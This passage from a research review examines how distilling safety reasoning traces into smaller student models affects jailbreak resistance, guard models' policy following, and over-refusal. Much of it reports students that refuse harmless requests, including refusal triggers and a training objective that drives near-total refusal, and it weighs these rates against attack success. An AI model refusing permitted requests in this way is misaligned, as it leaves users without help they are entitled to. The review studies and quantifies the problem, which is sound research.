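A test can differ from a student's training data in its wording, in the policy that applies, or in how much people agree on the right answer. A phishing email does the same harm in Swahili as in English, so a student that can already recognize requests for one only has to recognize them in new wording. A guard model given a game studio's own rules on cheating has to apply a policy it wasn't trained on. When someone asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, careful people disagree about the best reply, because a worried parent and a person in crisis might send the same message.

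If traces teach judgment, that judgment should carry over at least partly to all of these cases. If they only activate refusal behavior the student already had, the student should still handle new wording as long as it recognizes the harm, but the traces should help little with a new policy or a contested case.

### Agreement with the teacher and inherited judgment

Contested cases have no agreed answer, so researchers can't score a student's verdicts as right or wrong. They can instead measure how much of the teacher's judgment the student has learned, by taking the cases on which the two disagreed before distillation and counting how often the student agrees with the teacher afterward. This is a better measure than overall agreement, because two language models trained on similar text will agree on most cases anyway.

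Write $t(x)$ for the teacher's verdict on case $x$, $s_0(x)$ for the student's verdict before training and $s_1(x)$ for its verdict afterwards. The transfer rate is then

$$\Pr\left[s_1(x)=t(x)\mid s_0(x)\neq t(x)\right].$$

Suppose a teacher and an untrained student judge 100 new cases and agree on 80. After training, the student keeps those 80 verdicts and also agrees with the teacher on 6 of the other 20. Overall agreement is now 86%, but most of that was there before training. The transfer rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%.

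Even the transfer rate can mislead if the teacher makes the same decision in most of the disputed cases. Suppose it refuses in 15 of the 20 and complies in 5. A student that refuses everything would match the teacher in 15, a transfer rate of 75%, without having learned to tell any two cases apart. It would also refuse the harmless requests among the other 80 cases, so a fair test has to check those too.

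Standard safety benchmarks have this problem in an extreme form, because refusing is the right answer to nearly every prompt. Jiang and colleagues found that R1 responded safely to 84.7% of StrongREJECT's prompts. Wang and colleagues found that their 7B student, trained on R1's traces, responded safely to 99.0%. If both figures hold, the two models differed in safety on at least 14% of the prompts. This difference isn't a flaw in the student, since R1 was given a policy when it wrote the traces and a filter removed its failures. But it shows that a student can get a high safety rate by refusing more than its teacher would.

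### New wording for familiar harms

In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI reported that leaving non-English or encoded text out of the safety training data barely changed how well its models resisted jailbreaks in other languages or in encodings. But those models learned from their own traces and then from reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that a small model would generalise as well from a stronger model's text.

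A later attempt to pass on refusals across languages went badly. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on answers from a teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. (This is not the Zhang group that compared short and long traces.) The training data contained no reasoning. They tested the students on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher answered 3.1% of these prompts unsafely. The table shows the students' rates of unsafe answers.

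| Student | Before training | Trained on all the teacher's answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Distilling a safer model into three students made all of them less safe, Gemma by 16.6 percentage points. Llama's decline was within the variation between repeated runs, but the other two declines were larger than that. Full fine-tuning of Gemma gave nearly the same result as LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe.

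Unfamiliar languages don't explain this. Six of MultiJail's ten languages were missing from the training data, but the few improvements weren't limited to the other four. Llama became slightly safer in Chinese, which was in its training data, and in Italian, Swahili and Javanese, which weren't. Qwen became less safe in Swahili and Javanese. Before training, it had often failed to produce a sensible answer in Swahili, and as its answers became more fluent, more of them were harmful.

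The right-hand column of the table suggests that boundary refusals are a better explanation. Zhang and colleagues use this term for answers in which the teacher discusses a sensitive subject carefully without saying anything harmful, as in controversial history, role-play and multiple-choice questions about safe and unsafe replies. About a third of o1-mini's answers were of this kind. Training on the simple refusals alone left Llama and Qwen safer than before training and removed more than half of Gemma's increase.

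So the answers that took the most judgment to write did the most harm to the students trained on them. The training data included o1-mini's answers on risky subjects but not its reasons for stopping where it did. Adding the reasons might help, though nobody in this study trained a student with them. The gain from simple refusals should also be treated with some caution, because MultiJail has only harmful prompts and can't measure over-refusal.

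Students trained on fill-in templates resisted reworded requests about as well as students trained on longer traces, so coping with new wording is only weak evidence of judgment.

### Seven teachers, six students

Pathmanathan and Huang, at the University of Maryland, ran the broadest test of whether a better teacher makes a better student. Seven reasoning models wrote policy-based traces for prompts from STAR-41K, the larger collection from which Wang and colleagues selected STAR-1. The researchers trained six Instruct models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each teacher's traces, for 42 teacher-student pairs. They tested the students on StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and DAN (a collection of hand-written jailbreaks from the internet). None of the test prompts appears in STAR-41K.

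The larger teachers were safer themselves but didn't reliably produce safer students, and sharing a base model with the student didn't guarantee a better result. The gap between teacher and student remained after a further stage of reinforcement learning. These findings are some evidence against the view that students inherit a teacher's judgment, because if they did, teachers with better judgment should usually produce safer students.

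Pathmanathan and Huang then examined the students' failures by sampling eight responses to each harmful prompt instead of one. For a large share of the prompts on which a student's single response was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The student had learned to refuse these requests but didn't do so every time. If a student matches its teacher in six of eight samples, its transfer rate on that prompt is 75%, but a single-sample test would record either 0% or 100%.

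The next step was to find out where the unsafe responses come from. Let $G_{FT}$ be the trained student and $G_{base}$ the same model before training. For a text of $L$ tokens, Pathmanathan and Huang average the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at every position:

$$\overline{D}_{KL}(G_{FT}\,\|\,G_{base})=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}D_{KL}\big(G_{FT}(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\,\|\,G_{base}(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\big)$$

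A position where the two models make identical predictions adds nothing. If only two tokens are possible, and the trained student gives one of them a probability of 0.9 while the original gave it 0.1, that position adds 1.76. The average over a response is 0.35 if a fifth of the positions look like this and the rest match exactly, and 0.09 if only one in twenty does.

Unsafe responses had lower averages than safe ones, so they were closer to what the original model would have written. The difference was clearer in the models' internal states. Pathmanathan and Huang used cosine similarity to compare the states of the student and the original model at the last token of a response, and found them more alike after unsafe responses. They conclude that the student's failures are left over from the original model.

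This is plausible, but part of the pattern follows from the training data. Nearly all the traces respond safely to harmful prompts, so training changed the student most in the kind of text found in safe responses. Any other response would look more like the original model's, whether or not that model's habits had caused it.

A developer can still use this finding by sampling eight responses and keeping the one whose internal state is least like the original model's. The table shows the average reduction in attack success compared with taking a single response, and the average loss on two tests of general ability. All figures are relative percentages, so a 31% reduction would lower an attack success rate of 20% to about 14%. Negative numbers mean that attacks succeeded more often or ability improved.

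| How to choose among eight responses | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Loss in mathematics | Loss in general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −1.5 | 0.3 | −2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Student's own certainty | −46.2 | −75.5 | −87.2 | −6.0 | 5.8 |
| Highest KL divergence from the original | 19.1 | 17.0 | 31.9 | 29.8 | 36.4 |
| Internal state least like the original | 28.2 | 31.3 | 35.4 | 7.6 | 11.4 |

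Choosing by internal state cuts successful attacks by roughly a third. Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss of general ability minimal, which seems to understate an 11% drop in general knowledge. They also report much larger gains from picking the best network layer for each model and test, but this requires knowing the test results in advance, and they present it as an upper bound.

In the certainty row, the student's most confident responses were more often unsafe, perhaps because its old behaviour has had more training than its new behaviour. A developer who used confidence to pick the best answer, as people do in mathematics, would make the model more dangerous.

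Choosing responses by internal state still reduced successful attacks by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning. Llama Guard filtered the data, supplied the reward and judged the results, so the students may have learned some of its errors. The method did almost nothing against an iterative attack. Distillation had already cut that attack's success rate from 68% to 18% for the 7B Qwen student, and choosing among responses left it at 18%. The method also made little difference when Pathmanathan and Huang compared ordinary Instruct models with their pretrained versions, so the wavering seems to come from adding reasoning to a model rather than from fine-tuning in general.

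### New policies

Reasoning helped NVIDIA's guard models most when a policy allowed content that their training data had marked as harmful. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, is a later and much harder test. It has 3,000 policies written for 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including fraud, privacy and academic integrity. A model reads a conversation and a whole policy, then has to list every rule that the chatbot broke, usually about six.

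Each conversation comes with policies at three levels of difficulty. The easiest policy has about 16 rules, which the model can check separately. The middle one has about 29 rules, some of which change how others apply. For example, in one conversation, a user asks how to use a named person's public social-media posts. A basic rule requires the chatbot to say that its guidance isn't legal advice. An exception waives that rule if the user is under pressure from an editor, but then the chatbot must tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers approve. The hardest policy has about 33 rules with the same structure, but rewritten using an invented framework and its concepts, so ordinary ideas about safety don't help.

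The table shows how often each model listed exactly the right rules. In the lower half, the models judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already selected.

| Model | Separate rules | Interacting rules | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole policy at once* | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.8 | 30.1 | 10.6 |
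| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 30.2 | 13.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| *One rule at a time* | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard 8B | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

These scores fall partly because the policies get longer. GPT-5.5 gets a 16-rule policy exactly right 54% of the time, which implies about 96% accuracy on each rule if its errors are independent. At that accuracy, it would score 33% on 29 rules and 28% on 33 rules. Its actual score on interacting rules is 35.3%, so the extra rules alone could account for that drop, but not for the drop to 12.9% under an invented framework.

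By the same arithmetic, the 120B safeguard model should score 18% on interacting rules, but it scored 2%, so its performance dropped more than the arithmetic explains. Judging one rule at a time raises the score to 42.3%. The model can apply an exception placed beside the rule it modifies, but it fails when it has to find the connection in a long policy. With an invented framework, it scores only 8% even with the rules arranged this way.

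Extra reasoning also helped mainly with the harder policies. When GPT-5.5 reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score on a more lenient measure hardly changed for policies with separate rules, but it rose by 5.5 points for those with interacting rules and 14.5 points for those with an invented framework. This suggests that a guard's reasoning does more than restate a first impression, because otherwise it should have made about as little difference on the hard policies as on the easy ones.

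Many of the errors resembled those of a keyword filter. When the rules were separate, models often matched a phrase in the conversation without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was rejecting it. When the rules interacted, models applied exceptions because one detail fitted, and overlooked another detail that ruled the exception out.

Language models wrote SafePyramid's conversations and policies and voted on the correct answers. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the votes a little over 90% of the time, so no model could be expected to score 100%. SafePyramid tests how well a guard follows a policy, not what a student learned from a teacher. The safeguard models may not be distilled, and the test doesn't include GuardReasoner or NVIDIA's guards.

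DynaGuard came close to the bottom even though it was built for user-defined policies, so training on custom policies may not solve the problem. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how far such training generalizes. Their guard has 0.6 billion parameters and outputs a label without reasoning. They trained it on 1,000 safety cases, most of which appear in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation, or a log of an AI agent using tools. None included a custom policy.

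In a side experiment, Pham and colleagues added examples based on the training policies of PolicyGuardBench, a test of whether agents break rules. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Without policies in training | With policies in training |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.8 | 70.3 |
| DynaBench, other custom policies | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| ATBench, agent logs without custom policies | 66.4 | 66.5 |

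The extra training helped on policies from the same source but barely on DynaBench, where the guard must also apply policies it is given. If the guard had learned to read a policy and apply it, it should have improved on both. It seems to have learned PolicyGuardBench's policies, or perhaps just how that benchmark presents them.

Varying the format helped far more. The guard's F1 on PolicyGuardBench rose from 4.3 before any of this training to 64.8, even though the data contained no policies. But a guard that flags everything gets 66.7 on any test where half the items are violations, so a score in the mid-60s may not reflect much understanding of the rules. The guard never writes reasoning, so the experiment also doesn't show whether explanations would have helped it generalise from one set of policies to another.

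### Contested cases

Researchers tend to remove contested cases before training. Wang and colleagues say they wanted STAR-1 to contain only requests that people agree are harmful. The prompts they set aside included harmless ones and cases on which "even humans may struggle", such as political controversies that countries handle differently.

That is a sensible choice for a small safety dataset, since a teacher's answer to a disputed question might be wrong or offensive to many users. But it means STAR-1's students had no examples of R1 reasoning through such questions. The University of Maryland's student models were trained on the same collection, with its harm categories, so their 42 pairings also provide little evidence about contested cases.

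Tests also leave out these cases. SafePyramid's reviewers removed any conversation they examined if they disagreed with the official answer or found a rule ambiguous. This makes the scores more trustworthy but removes the conversations that would show whose judgment a model follows.

None of these projects compares a student's verdicts with its teacher's on contested cases, so no transfer rate is available. The closest evidence comes from two studies of general reasoning distillation, in which models learned mathematics, coding and other skills from a teacher but were not trained on safety traces.

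*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares distilled reasoning models with Instruct models of the same family. The models were given 1,000 short descriptions of everyday conduct from the ETHICS dataset and asked whether the conduct in each was wrong.

| Short moral questions | Instruct models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, ordinary instructions | 59.1% | 52.5% |
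| Refused to answer, ordinary instructions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Correct, told to ignore human values | 70.4% | 62.4% |

The refusal rate changed much more than accuracy did. The distilled models refused almost a third of questions that ask only for a moral opinion, where an answer would help nobody do harm. It is hard to say how much of the drop in accuracy comes from refusals. The scoring can't simply count every refusal as an error, because another group of models in the study has an accuracy of 25.7% and a refusal rate of 82.7%, which add up to more than 100%.

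ETHICS has a fixed answer for every question, so it tests whether models share a common moral view. Kini and colleagues didn't put the same questions to the teacher, R1, so it's unclear whether the students, which declined to answer many of them, inherited their caution from R1 or picked it up elsewhere.

The other study includes the teacher, but it measures effort rather than verdicts. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) take the first half of their title, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, from a Chinese idiom about a man who tries to copy the walk of the people of Handan, fails, and forgets how he used to walk. They gave R1, its six distilled students and six Instruct models arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems, and recorded how much each model wrote on each one.

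A student that had learned R1's way of thinking should write more on the problems where R1 writes more. To test this, Hu and colleagues took the logarithm of each model's reasoning length on every problem, standardised it within each task so that only relative length mattered, and correlated the results with R1's. The average correlation was 0.32 for the distilled students and 0.39 for the Instruct models, which had not learned from R1.

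The distilled students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but they distributed that length differently across problems. For example, if R1 wrote 100 tokens on an easy problem and 500 on a hard one, a student that wrote 300 on both would match R1's average without writing more for the harder problem. Hu and colleagues blame supervised fine-tuning, which weights every token of the teacher's text equally and doesn't show the student which steps mattered.

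The difference between 0.32 and 0.39 could easily be chance ($p = 0.09$), so the safer conclusion is that distillation didn't bring the students closer to R1, rather than that it pushed them away. The students solved more problems than the Instruct models, 90.0% on average compared with 85.7%, so they had learned something useful from R1 even if they hadn't picked up R1's pattern of which problems are harder.

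Both studies also treat the Instruct models as the students' starting point, but DeepSeek trained most of R1's students from other models. This difference may explain some of the refusals that Kini and colleagues found and some of the mismatch in effort that Hu and colleagues found.

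## How over-refusal changes

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. The distilled models in Kini and colleagues' study declined almost a third of a set of moral questions that nobody could misuse. Safety training usually makes over-refusal more common. Safety rates don't measure it because they count only responses to harmful prompts.

### Why refusal becomes the default

STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, and nearly all its examples end in a refusal. The training loss therefore never penalises a student model for refusing a harmless request. The student can reach the right verdict on nearly every training example by refusing everything, or by refusing whenever a prompt contains harmless wording that is common in the training data, such as "can you help me".

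Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such wording a refusal trigger. To test whether students learn these triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one for help retrieving documents from a cabinet legally. An "uncensored" Llama 3 8B model refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up prompts before training and all of them after fine-tuning on only harmful prompts and refusals. It still refused 96% when GPT-4o reworded the prompts more loosely, dropping details such as the cabinet.

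Adding ordinary instructions to the training data did little to reduce over-refusal. With about 22,000 of them, the student still refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. When 248 harmless prompts made from the refusal triggers replaced those instructions, it refused 1%, but attack success on one benchmark of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

These students learned from bare refusals, and Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the exact rates may not apply to students trained on traces. The mechanism probably still applies, because a student whose training traces all end in refusal has no example of reasoning that leads to compliance.

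### Counting both errors

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) tests each model on 100 harmful prompts and on 100 harmless ones that look harmful, then subtracts one refusal rate from the other:

$$\text{Cal} = R_{\text{harm}} - R_{\text{over}}.$$

A model scores 1 if it refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one, and 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of the harmful prompts, the third-highest rate among 17 models, but it also refused 49% of the harmless ones, so its score was 0.47, the second-lowest. GPT-4.1 Mini refused fewer of the harmful prompts, 90%, but had the highest score, 0.83.

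Cal treats the two errors as equally serious, which a developer might not. It also mixes up two ways in which models differ. One model may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may simply need less suspicion before it refuses. Signal detection theory separates the two, and *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals. Let $H$ be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

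$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right].$$

The quantity $d'$ measures how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and $c$ is its threshold for refusing. A lower $c$ means that the model refuses more readily. A model that refuses 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of 2 and a Cal of 0.68. A stricter model that refuses 97.7% and 50% has the same $d'$ but a Cal of 0.48. The formula assumes that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both types of prompt, which is only a rough approximation. By this measure, o4-mini is strict and also distinguishes the two types less well than GPT-4.1 Mini, with a $d'$ of about 1.8 compared with about 2.8.

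### Students that refuse too little

Before any added safety training, the R1-distilled models mostly err by answering harmful requests rather than by refusing harmless ones. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* compares the 32B R1-distilled model with R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model of R1's size.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Cal | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
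| R1 | 85% | 8% | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 65% | 8% | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 23% | 0.55 | 1.5 |

The student and V3 have almost the same Cal but need different fixes, because V3 refuses too many harmless prompts while the student fails to refuse a third of the harmful ones. The student also writes longer traces than R1, averaging 4,729 characters against 3,533, but the extra length hasn't made it better at refusing.

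The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning passes on the format of R1's reasoning but not the quality of its decisions, which the paper attributes to reinforcement learning. That may be right, but R1 is about 20 times larger than this student, and most of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used had nothing to do with safety. The comparison is therefore better evidence about general distillation than about distilling safety traces. With 100 prompts of each kind, the gap between 85% and 65% is unlikely to be chance, but a measured over-refusal rate of 8% could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from 4% to 15%.

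An analysis of 2,844 traces from several reasoning models suggests how the misses happen. When a trace presented the decision as difficult and gave arguments for both sides, the model was right on 81% of both harmful and harmless prompts. When a trace included an assessment of the request but presented the decision as obvious, the model was right on 97% of harmless prompts but only 61% of harmful ones. Harder prompts may lead to more deliberation, so these results don't show that deliberating would have prevented the misses.

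### Over-refusal by type of trace

Safety traces correct the under-refusal, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much over-refusal they cause. They trained each student on 1,000 harmful examples with one type of trace, plus 100 harmless questions from XSTest. The table shows the percentage of XSTest's other safe prompts that each student refused.

| Training traces | 7B | 8B | Qwen3-14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
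| Before training | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Copied from R1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| RealSafe prompt | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Improved prompt | 6.7 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Short | 12.0 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Template | 10.7 | 6.0 | 14.7 | 6.0 |
| No reasoning | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

The copied traces, which protected students least, added almost no over-refusal. The traces that protected them better added more, though which type added the most depended on the student. Short traces caused the most over-refusal in the 7B student but hardly any in the 32B student, in which the improved traces caused the most.

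Much of that reordering could be noise. The standard error of a rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 150 test prompts, a rate of 12.0% means 18 refusals and has a standard error of 2.7 points. Its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 18%. The 6.7% for improved traces means 10 refusals, with an interval of about 4% to 12%, so these two types of trace may not really differ. The gap between 12.0% and the 2.7% for copied traces is too large to dismiss in this way. Each student was also the product of a single training run, which adds uncertainty that the formula leaves out. (The 0.8% for the untrained 7B model fits two refusals out of 250 but no whole number out of 150, so that figure probably comes from the full set of safe prompts.)

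The 7B student trained without reasoning is the oddest case. It showed the usual side effect of safety training, refusing 10% of the harmless prompts, but it complied with as many attacks as it had before training.

The choice of teacher mattered about as much as the type of trace. When Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the improved traces instead of R1, the 7B student's over-refusal doubled from 6.7% to 13.3%, and its attack success rate also rose.

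### A hundred harmless examples

All these differences are small compared with the effect of the harmless examples. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the 7B student without them, over-refusal rose to as much as 54.7%, while attack success fell to between 1.3% and 2.0%, compared with 4.0% to 7.3% with them. Including one harmless example for every ten harmful ones therefore prevented most of the over-refusal but raised attack success by a few percentage points.

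But those 100 examples come from the same benchmark as the test questions. The students may still refuse harmless questions that look dangerous in ways XSTest doesn't cover, so the low rates in the table probably understate how often they over-refuse.

The overlap also makes Zhang and colleagues' comparison with earlier datasets unfair. On XSTest, STAR-1's 7B student refused 34.0% of safe prompts, and a 7B student trained on RealSafe's 15,000 examples refused 36.0%. Zhang and colleagues present their student's 6.7% refusal rate as an advantage of their traces, but STAR-1's student was not trained on XSTest's questions.

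Wang and colleagues had noticed the problem in STAR-1 and tried to fix it without using material from the test. GPT-4o rewrote each of the thousand harmful requests as a harmless one with a similar structure. R1 then wrote a trace and an answer for each, and GPT-4o kept the 915 examples whose responses were safe, well reasoned and complete. The researchers added 100, 500 or all 915 of these examples to STAR-1 and trained two R1-distilled models on each mixture.

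Adding the look-alikes raised the average rate of correct answering on XSTest from 68.9% to 78.1%. Even with almost as many harmless examples as harmful ones, the students failed to answer over a fifth of the safe prompts properly. The safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and the reasoning score rose slightly, from 56.3% to 57.2%.

### Drawing the boundary inside a topic

Some developers need models to draw finer distinctions than harmful versus harmless. A civics tutor should explain how an election works but might have to refuse to write propaganda about it. In September 2026, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (*Safety for Whom?*) tried to teach Qwen3-8B this kind of distinction by self-distillation. As in ThinkSafe, the student wrote its own refusals when instructed to refuse. Retrying with stronger instructions when it failed to refuse cut the share of prompts without a usable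 refusal from 19.9% to 0.2%.

The student was first trained on about 40,000 requests for political manipulation alone. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 2.0% to 74.0%, so the apparent generalisation was mostly the student learning to refuse.

Adding harmless data reduced over-refusal, and it helped more when the student had written the answers itself. Over-refusal was 15.2% with about 5,000 of SafeChain's harmless prompts and SafeChain's answers. It was 5.2% with the student's own answers to nearly the same prompts, though the student then gave slightly more unsafe responses. López-Ávila and colleagues checked the student's answers with a guard model but did not check SafeChain's, so who wrote the answers may not explain the whole difference.

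They then built pairs of prompts on the same political subject, one asking for manipulation and the other for something legitimate. On 1,539 new pairs, adding about 5,000 of the legitimate prompts to the training data cut refusals of legitimate requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of manipulative requests fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The same generator produced the training and test pairs, though from different source prompts, so the student may partly have learned how that generator words a legitimate request. The result also covers only one topic and one main model.

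### How the training objective can cause over-refusal

Training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't guarantee that the student will balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (November 2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B on its own outputs, with Qwen3 8B as the teacher. They used 6,000 WildJailbreak prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and tracked the refusal rate for each half throughout training.

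One study compared two ways of scoring the student's text. Token-level training compares the student's and teacher's predictions separately at each position. Sequence-level training scores the response as a whole, so the score for an opening word also depends on how closely the two models' predictions match for everything after it. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless prompts. The student trained at sequence level ended up refusing nearly all of them, while token-level training lowered the student's refusals of harmless prompts and raised its refusals of harmful ones.

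Strauss and colleagues prove why this can happen. At each position, sequence-level training pushes the student towards an altered version of the teacher,

$$\tilde T(v)\;\propto\;T(v)\,e^{-D_v},$$

where $T(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$, and $D_v$ is the reverse KL divergence between the two models' continuations after $v$. Suppose the teacher opens its reply to a harmless request with "Sorry" 17.5% of the time and "Sure" 82.5% of the time. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the models nearly agree on what follows "Sorry", and $D_v$ might be 1. Helpful answers vary much more, so after "Sure" it might be 5. The altered teacher then opens with "Sorry" 92% of the time. The student learns to refuse because refusals are easy to match.

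Neither the prompts nor the teacher's verdicts cause this over-refusal. The bias shouldn't affect OPSA or EOPSA, because they score individual tokens. SafeSteer's loss also works on individual tokens, and its students did not learn to over-refuse from a teacher that refuses everything.

### Traces, prompts or student

Across these experiments, the mix of prompts has the largest effect on over-refusal. Removing 100 harmless examples raised the 7B student's over-refusal rate by more than 40 points, while the choice among the safer types of trace changed it by only a few points. The student in the political experiment wrote all the refusals it was trained on and still over-refused heavily, so training on another model's style can't be the main cause.

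Long, policy-based traces don't seem to be necessary for over-refusal to rise. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* measured over-refusal on XSTest at 36.4% for STAR-1's 7B student and 41.2% for SafePath's, which had learned only an opening sentence. The untrained model's rate was 1.6%.

To limit over-refusal, the harmless training prompts have to resemble the harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues included ordinary instructions in their training data, but *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that their method still substantially increased refusals of harmless requests. This fits Xue and colleagues' finding that a few hundred matched prompts did more than thousands of generic ones.

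Over-refusal also varies with the student model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, STAR-1's 32B student refused 12.4% of safe prompts, while the 7B student trained on the same thousand examples refused 34.0%. A larger model may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar, even when the training data doesn't show the difference.

The wording of the safety responses also has some effect on over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety examples that contain only a refusal, only the reasons for refusing, or both. Students trained on the reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests than the others, and did best when the reasons were specific to the request. This suggests that a stock refusal is easier to overuse than an explanation of what is wrong with a particular request, although the responses in the study were not reasoning traces.

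### Better discrimination or a shifted threshold

A developer can easily reduce over-refusal by letting the model give more harmful answers, so the useful test is whether $d'$ improves. The table gives $d'$ for four changes in training, counting every safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal. The values are rough and can be compared only within a row, because the tests differ between rows.

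| Change in training | Safe on harmful prompts | Refusal of harmless prompts | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political refusals only, López-Ávila and colleagues | 73.7 → 99.9 | 2.0 → 74.0 | 2.69 → 2.35 |
| Look-alikes added to STAR-1, Wang and colleagues | 94.0 → 90.3 | 31.1 → 21.9 | 2.05 → 2.07 |
| Legitimate halves of political pairs added, López-Ávila and colleagues | 91.9 → 87.7 | 32.9 → 4.2 | 1.84 → 2.89 |
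| Improved traces and 100 harmless examples, 7B, Zhang and colleagues | 36.7 → 93.3 | 0.8 → 6.7 | 2.07 → 3.00 |

Training on political refusals alone made the student far stricter and, if anything, slightly worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. STAR-1's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones made its students less strict without changing how well they told the two apart. This is still useful, since a developer may prefer a less strict model, but it doesn't show that the students learned to recognise harmless requests.

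The political pairs improved discrimination by a wide margin, at least on pairs from the same generator. Zhang and colleagues' improvement is harder to trust because the baseline rests on two refusals and the student had trained on questions from the test. When trained without the harmless examples, the same student had a $d'$ of only about 2 at its highest rate of over-refusal, no better than before training, so the traces alone don't seem to have improved discrimination.

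*ThinkSafe* reports the most encouraging result on general requests. For Qwen3-8B, unsafe responses fell from an average of 26.0% to 5.6% across three benchmarks. Its averages imply that over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%, or from one to three of 250 prompts. Rates that low make $d'$ very imprecise, but a change in threshold alone would be unlikely to prevent that many unsafe responses with so small an increase in over-refusal.

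These gains can't be credited to the reasoning, because none of the experiments held the prompts fixed and compared both error rates on matched pairs with and without traces. Ri and colleagues made a similar comparison without training, by switching reasoning on and off in four reasoning models and sampling 32 responses to each prompt in each setting. In every model, at least 70% of prompts kept the same majority verdict. Reasoning made three of the models comply more often and the fourth refuse more often, and it didn't reduce both errors in any of them.
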